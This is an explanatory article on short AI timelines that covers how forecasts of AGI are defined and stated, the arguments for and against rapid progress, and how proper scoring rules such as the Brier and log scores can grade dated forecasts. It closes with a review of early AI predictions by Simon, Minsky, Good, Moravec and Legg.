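# Short AI timelines and the judgement of early predictions of rapid AI progress

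## What a short AI timeline is and what forms the forecasts take

A short AI timeline is a forecast that artificial intelligence (AI) able to do most human intellectual work, or to transform the economy, will arrive within years rather than many decades. The term now covers any forecast that places much of its probability within roughly the next ten years. Academics, company heads and professional forecasters have all made such predictions, and the years described in a few of the early ones have now arrived. People disagree about how accurate those forecasts were. They disagree partly about AI, but a good deal of the disagreement arises because two forecasters can name the same year while holding different beliefs about different events.

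### The event behind the date

Most forecasters predict when one of three kinds of AI will arrive. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Transformative AI is AI that affects the economy and society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The research group AI Impacts, which has polled AI researchers since 2016, asks about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning AI that can do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers.

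AGI is the most loosely defined of these terms. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, defines it as systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. The philosopher Toby Ord collected several other definitions in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the best-known holders of short timelines, sets a much higher bar and forecasts when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel forecasts when AI will learn on the job as quickly as a person does in any white-collar role, which a system might be unable to do at all even if it met the review's definition.

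The term "transformative AI" has a different problem. Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI scenarios, points out that a capable enough system in a laboratory does not transform society until people adopt it widely. So a forecaster who uses the term needs to say whether the date is for when such a system exists or for when society changes.

A forecast's date can shift by decades depending on which event it predicts. In the newest AI Impacts survey, which researchers answered in December 2024, the combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2042. The survey also asked about "full automation of labor", when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. A Hungarian press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives the 50% date for that event as 2098. The two dates are 56 years apart even though the events seem nearly identical,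 since HLMI means machines that beat workers at every task, and such machines should beat them at every occupation too. The researchers who ran the survey say they do not know why the gap is so large. Convergence Analysis, writing about the same gap in earlier rounds, suspected that the word "automation" made respondents think of machines in actual use, even though the instructions told them to consider only feasibility. This seems likely, since even *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes full automation as requiring economic deployment, which the survey's definition does not.

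Ord adds that these thresholds blur as AI gets close to them. He compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain: hikers can see it plainly from the valley, but once inside they cannot agree on when they entered. A February 2026 piece in *Nature* argued that current systems already count as AGI. Ord sets a higher bar but accepts that the matter is now debatable.

### A year is a summary of a distribution

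Careful forecasters assign probabilities to many possible years for the arrival of AGI, rather than predicting a single date. They can summarize this probability distribution in several ways. The median is the date by which they give AGI a 50% chance of having arrived. The mode is the date they consider most likely. They can also give the probability that AGI will arrive by a particular year, such as 20% by 2030.

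The dates used to summarise a forecast can be far apart. In the distribution that Ord reproduces, Kokotajlo's mode is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that the event will have happened by then. His median is 2030. His 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. The median is later than the mode because the curve rises steeply and then trails off over decades. A journalist could report this forecast as "2028", "2030" or "some time in the next 25 years, probably", and each would be accurate in its way.

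An invented example shows how much a median can hide. Anna's median for AGI is 2030 and Ben's is 2050.

| Chance that AGI has arrived | by 2030 | by 2035 | by 2050 | by 2080 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50% | 68% | 85% | 93% |
| Ben | 8% | 25% | 50% | 75% |

Anna and Ben might well support the same precautions, even though their medians alone would make them seem far apart in their views. Ben gives AGI a one-in-four chance of arriving by 2035, which is a serious chance of something so consequential. If AGI arrives in 2034, Ben will only have seen something happen that he thought fairly unlikely. If 2035 passes without it, Anna will be in much the same position, because she gave that a 32% chance.

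For this reason, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving two points on the curve instead of one. It suggests summarising the researchers' views as a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103. Ord also objects to giving a single year. He writes that academics may hope people will read it as a median, but most people take it as the moment from which they may start complaining that nothing has happened.

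### Four ways to state a forecast

The simplest form is a bare date, which is easy to remember but also easy to mock once the year has passed. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". A month later he said "possibly" by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly no later than 2030. The second statement is more informative because it also shows that he thought a date after 2030 very unlikely.

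Other forecasters publish a distribution, or several points on one. In 2022, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. No single event can refute a forecast like this unless the forecaster had ruled that event out, but readers can still compare the forecast with a rival distribution.

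A scenario is a dated story of how events might unfold. Examples include Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, from 2021, and *AI 2027*, which he later wrote with colleagues. A detailed scenario makes dozens of intermediate claims that readers can check long before the end of the story, but the detail also makes the whole story improbable. Ten independent claims, each 80% likely, have only about an 11% chance of all coming true. Claims in a real scenario are more correlated, which raises that chance, but people who write scenarios still do not expect every part to happen. Ord notes that by the time Kokotajlo and his colleagues were writing *AI 2027*, 2027 was an illustrative early case and no longer Kokotajlo's median, though many news outlets reported it as a precise prediction.

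The fourth form is a quantitative model, which calculates a date from assumptions that readers can inspect and change. Cotra's 2020 *Bio Anchors* model used the human brain as a guide to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative system, then projected when someone could afford it. Convergence Analysis notes that Cotra's personal timeline closely matched her model's in 2020 but was much shorter by 2022, so anyone grading her forecasts has to decide whether to grade the model's or her own.

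### Why some people expect it soon

Much of the case for short timelines rests on growth in computing power. Models have improved fairly steadily as developers trained them with more computation, and the scaling hypothesis holds that this will continue. In early 2025 developers were increasing training computation more than fourfold a year, while better algorithms were making each unit of computation about three times as effective. Together these give a twelvefold yearly rise in effective compute, which is computation adjusted for gains in algorithms. Effective compute rose roughly 300,000-fold between GPT-2, a 2019 language model that could barely stay on topic for a few paragraphs, and GPT-4, which in 2023 outscored most school-leavers on university entrance exams. At twelvefold a year, another rise of that size takes about five years, so holders of short timelines infer that a similar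 jump in ability is due around 2028. The arithmetic is sound as long as the inputs keep growing. The inference from computation to ability is weaker, because it extends a past pattern and does not show which abilities will appear when.

A second argument is based on attempts to measure ability directly. A system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled human would take. In early 2025 the best models managed software and research tasks of just under an hour, and the trend, if it continued, would reach tasks of several weeks by the end of 2028. An AI that could work alone for weeks could take over whole projects, while earlier systems could only help with parts of them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that the best systems now complete AI research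 tasks that take human experts hours to days. So the trend has continued so far, at least on tasks that evaluators know how to set and mark.

Another argument is that AI will speed up AI research. The work is almost entirely digital, success is often easy to measure, and the companies best placed to automate it have the most to gain. If AI systems take over enough of the work, progress could accelerate even without faster growth in computing power, and forecasts that extrapolate from past progress would give dates that are too late.

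There is now a fair amount of evidence for the first half of this argument. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that by November 2026 Claude, Anthropic's model, was writing more than 90% of the code that the company merged, and OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a test of research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, against 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Most of these figures come from the companies, and most of them measure activity. It is much less clear how much faster the research is going. Anthropic's researchers put their own productivity gain at about fourfold, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls a likely overstatement.

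Forecasts of future AI progress vary. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without human help will exist by the end of 2028. In August 2025, experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) answered a related question, giving an 8–20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029. The two forecasts do not directly contradict each other, because an AI might build its successor without tripling that growth.

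### Why others expect it later

Sceptics often start from abilities they think current systems lack. They most often name continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training, as a new employee does in the first months of a job. Patel's median forecast for AI with this ability is 2032. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects AGI within years but counts continual learning among the breakthroughs still missing.

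Tsvi makes a deeper version of the objection in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with Abram, a fellow AI risk researcher who put about 50% on runaway self-improving AI by 2029. Tsvi holds that a strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas, and that evolution found them through an enormously rich search while human engineers have only a few. He points out that language models need far more data than people to learn the same thing, and do poorly on truly novel problems given how much they know. He objects most to an inference he thinks his opponents leave unstated, that AI will soon master truly novel tasks because it has already mastered many new ones, and he asks what justifies it.

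Abram concedes most of the observations but replies that the developers have already changed method twice when the old one was reaching its limit. Training on human text alone limits a model to roughly what humans can write. In 2022 OpenAI added training on human judgements of the model's answers, which moved the limit to what humans can recognise as good. In 2024 it added training on problems with checkable solutions, where human ability sets no obvious limit. Abram also thinks that researchers need not solve everything. They can retry a problem as often as they like, and they only need to give AI the abilities that speed up research, after which it can help with the rest.

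Later evidence partly supports both of them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports that AI systems, working without help, have since found better solutions than human experts to a problem in AI safety research. It also reports that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks from OpenAI's own research that experienced people complete in hours or days. Developers improve AI systems fastest at what they can test, so abilities that nobody knows how to test may be lagging behind without showing up in any trend line.

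Someone can accept every claim about capability and still object that adoption will be slow. Ord told Robert Wiblin in an interview that even a superintelligent system might resemble an exceptionally bright new graduate who is not yet ready for a senior job. He estimated that it could take anywhere from six months to 20 years to reach senior competence, depending on the job. This lag matters much more for forecasts of transformative AI than for forecasts of what a system can do in a laboratory.

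The last group of objections concerns limits on inputs. At the rate of chip sales in early 2025, AI chips would use about 4% of American electricity by 2028, and another tenfold expansion would take that to 40%, so growth has to slow. Research also has bottlenecks. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* presents his view that coding may not be what holds AI research back, since somebody still has to choose the experiments and invent the new designs. Limits on inputs also help explain why many forecast distributions peak early. If computing power cannot grow at this rate much beyond 2030, the years before the slowdown are the most likely time for a breakthrough, and a forecaster who sees none by then should expect a long wait. 80,000 Hours (2025), a careers charity, had argued that AGI could arrive by 2030, but it also told readers there was a good chance it would not.

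### What counts as short has changed

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, observed in her newsletter, *Rising Tide*, that the debate has shifted (Toner 2025). Before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, she recalls, people with "short timelines" argued that very advanced AI might come within 10 or 20 years, so preparation should begin at once. Their opponents saw no sign of it in the next 30 years or so. The burden of proof was heavy, and Toner mentions a 2016 post that used 8,500 words to defend a probability of just over 10% by 2036. Now, as Ord summarises her essay, many firm believers in long timelines expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years. People with roughly those dates were once called alarmist. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI whom Ord picks as a good example of long timelines, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote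 work.

Toner was describing people who follow AI closely. A reader who replied to her essay on an online forum recalled that a room of computational physicists, asked whether AI could soon replace them, had laughed and answered "not in our lifetimes". If sceptics have moved towards the old short-timeline view, their shift shows that recent progress surprised them, but it does not show that the view is correct, because they could have moved too far.

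The change in usage also makes it unclear whose forecasts are being judged. As late as 2024, Convergence Analysis still counted anything up to about 15 years as short. Someone who gave AGI a 10% chance by 2036 and someone who expected it in 2027 have both held "short timelines", but events could easily count against one forecast and not the other.

### Five things "vindicated" can mean

When people say that events have vindicated an early forecaster, they may mean any of the following.

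1. The date was right: the event happened at or near the time the forecaster gave.
2. The direction was right: AI developed the way the forecaster said it would, for example towards general systems that do office work, whatever the year.
3. The pace was right: progress came at about the predicted speed, which observers can estimate from milestones before the final event.
4. The mechanism was right: progress came for the reasons the forecaster gave, such as more training computation and not a new theory of the mind.
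5. The forecaster was nearer than rivals: the prediction missed, but by less than the alternatives on offer at the time.

Suppose that in 2021 one person predicted that automated coding would lead to AGI in 2027, and another predicted AGI in 2070. AGI then arrives in 2034 through automated coding. The first forecaster got the date wrong by seven years. Progress also took thirteen years instead of six, a little under half the predicted pace. But the forecaster was right about the direction and the mechanism, and came much closer than the rival, who was off by 36 years. An admirer and a critic could both describe this forecast accurately and reach opposite verdicts.

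Forecasters can be right about the direction of AI progress, closer than their rivals, or right about the date, and these are not equally hard. Almost anyone who expected AI to improve a lot can claim to have got the direction right, including people whose dates were badly wrong. Whether a forecaster was closer than rivals depends heavily on which rivals one picks. Getting the date right is the hardest, and nobody can be credited with that yet for the main event, which has not happened. A year that passes without it would not necessarily refute a forecast, since even Kokotajlo's distribution puts about a tenth of its probability after 2050.

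## How a dated forecast can be scored before and after its date

A forecaster who gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2030 thinks it will probably come later or never, but takes an early arrival seriously. Calling that forecast right or wrong in 2030 would ignore the probability the forecaster gave. Statisticians instead use scoring rules, formulas that turn a stated probability and an outcome into a number. The same formulas can give a provisional score to a forecast of something that has not happened yet, and by most definitions AGI has not.

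### The Brier score and the log score

Let q be the probability that a forecaster gives to an event, and let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasting, is the squared difference between the two:

Brier score = (q − x)²

After a forecast's date has passed, graders can use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 30% forecast scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it does not. Graders average the score over all of a forecaster's questions, and lower is better. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25, so that is a natural baseline. Graders have used this score on the 2016 survey of AI researchers, since the forecast dates for some of its nearer milestones have passed.

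The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

log score = log₂(q) if the event happens, log₂(1 − q) if it does not

Logarithmic scores are zero or negative, and higher is better. With base-2 logarithms, a 30% forecast scores −1.74 bits if the event happens and −0.51 bits if it does not.

Both scores are "proper". *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a proper rule as one under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability she believes. Some reasonable-looking rules are not proper. Suppose a forecaster's score were the probability she had given to what happened. If she believed an event had a 30% chance, her expected score would be 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58 if she reported 30%, but 0.70 if she reported 0%.

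Under the Brier score, a forecaster cannot expect to gain by exaggerating. If she believes an event has probability p and states q, her expected score, where lower is better, is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). She cannot change the second term, and the first is smallest when q equals p. Under the log score, where higher is better, she expects p log(q) + (1 − p) log(1 − q), which is also highest when q equals p. Dawid and Musio (2014) show in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* that, under any scoring rule with this property, the expected penalty for misstating a belief measures the gap between the stated belief and the real one. For the Brier score, the penalty is the square of the gap.

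Scoring encourages honesty only in people who care about their score. As *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out, optimistic forecasts bring in funding and talent, which probably matter more to the head of an AI company than a slightly better score.

The Brier and log scores differ most at extreme probabilities. Suppose one sceptic gives AGI a 1% chance of arriving by some date, another gives it 0.1%, and it arrives by then. Their Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.98 and 1.00, but their log scores are −6.6 and −10.0. A forecaster who had said 0% would get a log score of minus infinity. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the log score when the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities matters. It matters here because a government might reasonably prepare for a 1% chance of AGI and ignore a much smaller one.

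Using either formula also requires somebody to decide whether x is 1 or 0. A commenter on Ord's essay for Forethought expected people to argue for years over whether AI had passed some of the essay's suggested milestones, as they already do about AGI. The calculations below assume that the forecasters have agreed on an event and on who will judge it.

### Calibration needs many events

A forecaster is well calibrated if about 30% of the events she gives a 30% chance happen, and likewise for every other probability she uses. Calibration alone does not make her useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. A good forecaster is also sharp, meaning that her probabilities are as near to 0% or 100% as the evidence allows. Gneiting notes that scoring rules take account of both qualities.

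One event cannot show whether a forecaster is calibrated. If someone gives a 30% chance that AGI will arrive by 2030, the observed frequency will be either 0% or 100%, and the mismatch with 30% is not evidence of bad calibration. Even a hundred independent events give only a rough answer, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster who said 30% each time would usually see between 21 and 39 of them happen. Asking a hundred people about AGI does not help, because all of their forecasts depend on the same event.

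Scores have a similar problem with luck. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) finds that a 100-question tournament is too short to identify the best forecasters reliably. In one of its examples, all 100 questions are coin tosses. A perfect forecaster says 50% every time, and a worse one says 40% or 60% at random. The worse forecaster gets the better Brier score whenever 56 or more of the random guesses lean toward the actual outcome, which happens about 14% of the time. If ten such guessers enter, at least one beats the perfect forecaster about 77% of the time.

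A longer record does reveal skill. The same paper quotes the finding that superforecasters stayed accurate across hundreds of questions for two consecutive years. If they had only been lucky, they would have fallen back towards the average. No forecaster has a comparable record on the arrival of AGI.

### Two forecasters and one event

A single event can still favour one forecaster over another. Suppose A gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2036 and B gives it 10%. If it arrives by then, the difference between their log scores is

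log₂(0.4 / 0.1) = 2 bits in A's favour.

If it does not, the difference is

log₂(0.9 / 0.6) ≈ 0.58 bits in B's favour.

Each bit doubles the odds an onlooker should give one forecaster's view over the other's. Someone who trusted A and B equally at first should favour A by four to one if the predicted event happens by the date, and B by three to two if it doesn't. Four to one is fairly strong evidence, but a prior belief that B was a much better judge could easily outweigh it.

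A real dispute involved similar numbers. *Where AI forecasting stands today* summarises Cotra's *Bio Anchors* model as giving transformative AI a better than 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. A critic on the forum LessWrong claimed a big win over her report. A friend of Cotra's replied with a guess that she would have given about 10% to the years from 2025 to 2036, while some people with shorter timelines might have said 40%. An arrival in those years would therefore put them ahead by a couple of bits, which the friend did not think was massive. The friend added that AGI might still not arrive by 2036, and that some short-timeline forecasters had put a lot of their probability on years that had already passed.

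That last caveat can remove most of the advantage. The table splits the forecasts of Anna and Ben, the invented pair, into separate periods.

| AGI arrives | Anna gave | Ben gave | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 50% | 8% | Anna ahead by 2.64 bits |
| 2031–2035 | 18% | 17% | Anna ahead by 0.08 bits |
| 2036–2050 | 17% | 25% | Ben ahead by 0.56 bits |
| 2051–2080 | 8% | 25% | Ben ahead by 1.64 bits |
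| After 2080, or never | 7% | 25% | Ben ahead by 1.84 bits |

If AGI arrives in 2033, most people would say that Anna had won, and a grader who asked only whether AGI had come by 2035 would put her ahead of Ben by 1.44 bits. They would tie if the grader used the finer periods, because they gave almost the same probability to 2031–2035. Anna had put half of hers on the years before 2031.

The log score depends only on the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, so probability placed on 2030 earns no credit if AGI arrives in 2033. Graders who want to reward near misses can ask a series of questions (has AGI arrived by 2030, by 2035, by 2050, by 2080?) and add up the Brier scores. Dawid and Musio show that adding proper scores gives another proper score. For an arrival in 2033, Anna's total is 0.38 and Ben's is 0.88, so Anna clearly does better, since lower Brier scores are better. Both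 methods encourage honest forecasts, but they rank Anna and Ben differently, so the grader should choose the method before knowing the result.

### What a missed date costs

Suppose a rival forecaster gave AGI a 3% chance of arriving by a certain date, and the date passes without it. The table shows how much worse various forecasters score than that rival.

| Chance given to AGI by the date | Bits lost to the rival |
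|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 |
| 30% | 0.47 |
| 50% | 0.96 |
| 90% | 3.3 |
| 99% | 6.6 |

If the predicted event hasn't happened by its date, a forecaster who gave it a 30% chance should lose little of an onlooker's trust. A forecaster who gave it 90% should lose most of that trust, because the odds against that forecaster have grown almost tenfold.

The loss therefore depends on the probability the forecaster gave, and the headline year is a poor guide to its size. If 2028, Kokotajlo's most likely year, passes without the event, he will be only about 0.4 bits behind the rival who gave it 3%, because he gave it a 27% chance of happening by then. Amodei risks a much larger loss with his statement that powerful AI would almost certainly come no later than 2030. If "almost certainly" means 95%, he would lose about 4.3 bits for a miss.

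A forecast can be scored fairly while its event is still pending, as statisticians routinely do with survival times when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Dawid and Musio describe a family of proper scores for such cases. In the logarithmic version, if the event has not happened yet, the forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to its not having happened by now. The table above is based on this score.

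One important condition is that the grader's stopping date must not depend on how close the event is. A critic who publishes a scorecard just before a widely expected breakthrough violates this condition, as does an admirer who waits until just after one.

### How a forecast should change when nothing happens

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance by the end of 2026 and a 60% chance by the end of 2030. Then 2026 ends without it. Her original forecast put 30 points of probability on 2027–2030 and 40 points on later years or never. Those 70 points are all that remain, so she rescales them to make 100%:

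chance by 2030 = (0.6 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.3) ≈ 43%

Her probability of AGI by 2030 has fallen from 60% to 43%, but her probability of AGI from 2027 to 2030 has risen from 30% to 43%, since AGI can no longer arrive earlier. If she still says 60%, she needs to point to something else she has learned.

The same calculation can push a median back by years. Cotra's 2022 forecast gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030. If it hasn't arrived by then and nothing else changes, her 50% chance by 2040 becomes 41% and her 60% chance by 2050 becomes 53%. Her median would move from 2040 to the late 2040s. A newspaper could report this as a loss of confidence in AI, even though she had only updated her original forecast for the years that had passed.

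An honest forecaster's median can recede forever. Someone who thinks AGI has a steady 10% chance of arriving in each year, if it has not come already, will always have a median about six and a half years away. People will mock this forecaster, who will also lose 0.15 bits for each year without AGI, or 1.5 bits over a decade, relative to a sceptic who gave AGI no chance.

Forecasters also learn other things over time, and the new evidence can easily outweigh the passing of a year. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecaster at the AI safety group Redwood Research raised the chance of fully automated AI research and development by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%, because AIs had performed unexpectedly well on very large software engineering tasks whose results are easy to check. This multiplies the odds by a bit more than two, which makes sense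 only if the new results were a bit more than twice as likely if automation comes by the end of 2028 as if it does not. The forecaster calls these guesses "pretty reflectively unstable".

A forecaster should change her dates only to the extent that news surprises her. If she already expected AI to pass a certain test this year, her dates reflect that, so she should move them very little when it passes.

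### Short forecasts are tested first

By these calculations, a short forecast can be scored as too early much sooner than a long one. A forecast that AGI will arrive in 2027 can be wrong by 2028, while a forecast of 2060 cannot be shown to be too early until the 2060s. Before then, the long forecast can fail only if AGI arrives sooner than predicted.

So until AGI arrives, the forecaster who gave less probability to its arriving by now is ahead. If A and B each spread their probability evenly over the years to 2036, B's lead grows slowly while AGI has not arrived, to a maximum of 0.58 bits. If AGI arrives in that period, A moves to a lead of 2 bits. B can therefore be ahead until the day AGI arrives, even if A's view of AI is correct. The absence of AGI so far is some evidence against short timelines, but only weak evidence against a forecaster like A.

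Early arrival counts far more heavily against a confident forecast of long timelines. If AGI arrived by 2036, a sceptic who had given that a 1% chance would end up 5.3 bits behind A, which multiplies the odds in A's favour by 40. A sceptic who had given it 10% would be much less far behind.

Long forecasts take a long time to test, so there is little evidence about how accurate they usually are. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) found that most technology forecasts look only three to five years ahead, and that there are very few assessments of long-range accuracy. One of the few it reports is by Fye and colleagues, who found that about 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of those looking 11 or more years ahead. Graders in 2011 judged 13 predictions correct in another group of 18.

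Rates like these depend heavily on how hard the questions are. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda, contrasts asking whether the United States will be a nation in ten years with asking whether a particular senator will be its president. Anyone can get the first right, so a high success rate is weak evidence of skill until it is compared with what an ordinary forecaster would have scored on the same questions.

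### What intermediate predictions add

Forecasters can be scored before AGI arrives on their predictions about what should happen on the way, such as test results, company revenue or the share of AI research that AI does itself. There can be dozens of these predictions, and they come due within a year or two, so they allow at least a rough check of calibration. Waiting for AGI would take longer, and by then it may be of little use to know whose forecasts to trust.

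The best intermediate questions are those on which people with rival views disagree. Suppose holders of short timelines give a milestone a 90% chance by next year and sceptics give it 30%. If it happens, the first group gains 1.6 bits on the sceptics, nearly as much as A would gain from the arrival of AGI. If both groups had said 90%, neither would gain on the other, however impressive the milestone. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey designed with the short-timelines view in mind. About half of its questions concerned tests related to AI research and development, because in the *AI 2027* scenario automating that work drives everything else. The other half concerned effects in the world, including revenue and AI-enabled cyberattacks.

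Using the results to judge AGI forecasts assumes that people who do well on near-term questions will also do well on the long-term one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that this may not hold. Someone can be well calibrated on whether a model will score above 90% on a named test this year and badly calibrated on when AI will match general human ability. *Forecasting AI Progress* listed the link between short-term and long-term calibration as a question that still needed research.

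Large projects have still relied on short-term accuracy as a guide to long-term accuracy. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) draws on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 170 people answered 59 questions about long-run dangers to humanity. Half were superforecasters, whom the organisers chose for their success in short-term contests, and half were experts in the subjects. The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. The paper treats these forecasts as the gold standard for future biological catastrophes. That is reasonable if nothing better exists, but a forecaster's record on next year's events is indirect evidence of their accuracy about the next century.

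The assumption is safer when the near-term and long-term questions depend on the same cause. If a forecaster expects AGI in 2030 because AI will take over AI research, slow automation of that research is direct evidence against the date. A forecast of AI revenue is much less relevant to the date, since revenue could grow enormously from systems that never get close to AGI.

On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% by 2023, near the level of human experts. Anyone who predicted that rise deserves credit. But researchers found that GPT-4 could guess a hidden answer option from the exam 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen some of the questions in training. If it did, a correct prediction of its score is less informative about its ability.

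Intermediate predictions also tend to succeed or fail together. If a new training method improves results on ten coding tests, a forecaster who predicted all ten has been right about roughly one thing, and adding up ten separate gains in bits would greatly exaggerate the evidence. A grader can partly avoid this error by estimating a single overall speed of progress, as the pace-of-progress method does for *AI 2027*, but a grader who extends that speed to AGI assumes that the remaining steps are no harder than the ones already taken.

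## What the record of predictions before the 2010s shows

Milestones are a substitute for the real test of a forecast, which is whether it comes true by its date. Several well-known forecasts of human-level AI are now old enough to check this way, and people often cite them as proof that AI is always twenty years away. Some did fail badly, but others are still open, and the person credited with the most embarrassing one may never have made it.

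### The forecasts and their outcomes

Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky helped found AI research in the 1950s. I. J. Good was a mathematician and codebreaker, Hans Moravec is a roboticist, Vernor Vinge was a computer scientist and novelist, Ray Kurzweil is an inventor, and Shane Legg co-founded the AI company DeepMind. The outcomes below are based on the assumption that AGI has not arrived, which is true by most definitions.

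| Forecaster | Year | Forecast | Outcome by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon | 1957 | A computer will be world chess champion within ten years | Thirty years late: a computer beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon | 1960 | Machines will be able to do any human work within twenty years | Failed |
| Good | 1962 | An explosion in machine intelligence in about 1978 | Failed |
| Minsky | 1967 | The problem of creating AI "substantially solved" within a generation | Failed |
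| Good | 1970 | A machine that far surpasses any human intellect in about 1994, give or take ten years | Failed |
| Moravec | 1988 | Human-level AI in about 2010 | Failed |
| Vinge | 1993 | The means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years; he would be surprised if it came after 2030 | First date missed, second open |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | A computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 | Open |
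| Legg | 2011 | A 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028 | Open |

Simon's 1957 talk is best known for the general claim that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create". He expected their range to match that of the human mind "in a visible future", which is too vague to check. His prediction that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do" is easier to check. Writers often date it to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, a study for Open Philanthropy, traced it to 1960. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep the jobs in which machines had the smallest advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting anything like HLMI. That seems right insofar as Simon did not claim that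 machines would do everything more cheaply than people, but he did claim that they would be technically able to do any human work by 1980, and they were not.

The forecast most often quoted as Minsky's is probably not his. In 1970 *Life* magazine reported that he expected "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied saying this when he saw it in print, and he still called the quotation "made up" in an interview published in 1997. The journalist, Brad Darrach, was a careless reporter. He called Alan Turing "Ronald", and he described a robot that could barely negotiate a straight corridor as fit to explore the Moon for months without help. A scientist who had spent a lot of time with him said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Minsky's authentic statements were vaguer. In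 1961 he said that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", and he died in 2016. His 1967 forecast, which gave a timeframe of a generation, was firmer, and a generation of any ordinary length had passed by the late 1990s.

I. J. Good was unusual among the early forecasters because he kept revising his predictions. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. Between 1962 and 1970 his central date for a much more capable machine moved from 1978 to 1994. His expected wait had grown from 16 years to 24, so he had become less confident that the machine would come soon.

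The later forecasters in the table relied more on computer hardware. Moravec extrapolated the growth of computing power until it matched his estimate of the human brain's, and Kurzweil made a similar argument. Legg gave a probability distribution, with a 10% chance of AGI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, and 2025 as the most likely year. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026), an unsigned compilation of 29 failures, includes Legg, although it concedes that his date was "a modal estimate, not a promise". Calling his forecast a failure treats the most likely year as a deadline. Legg gave AGI less than a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2025, so its absence leaves his logarithmic score less than one bit worse than that of a sceptic who had ruled it out.

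### One wave of hype or several

Muehlhauser wanted to know whether past forecasters had been too optimistic about human-level AI often enough that people today should correct for it. He read or skimmed several histories of the field, looked up the originals of many published predictions, and tried to work out what he would have believed at the time. He concluded that the field had one great wave of hype about human-level AI, from 1956 to about 1973, and that popular accounts exaggerate even that one.

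Some researchers of the period were optimistic because they thought the ability to play chess well was the core of all intelligence, so a program that mastered chess would be most of the way to human intelligence. Others expected to find out how the mind works within a few years. But this optimism was never universal. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. Most were much more cautious than Simon, though the majority expected such machines within 50 years, which was still too early.

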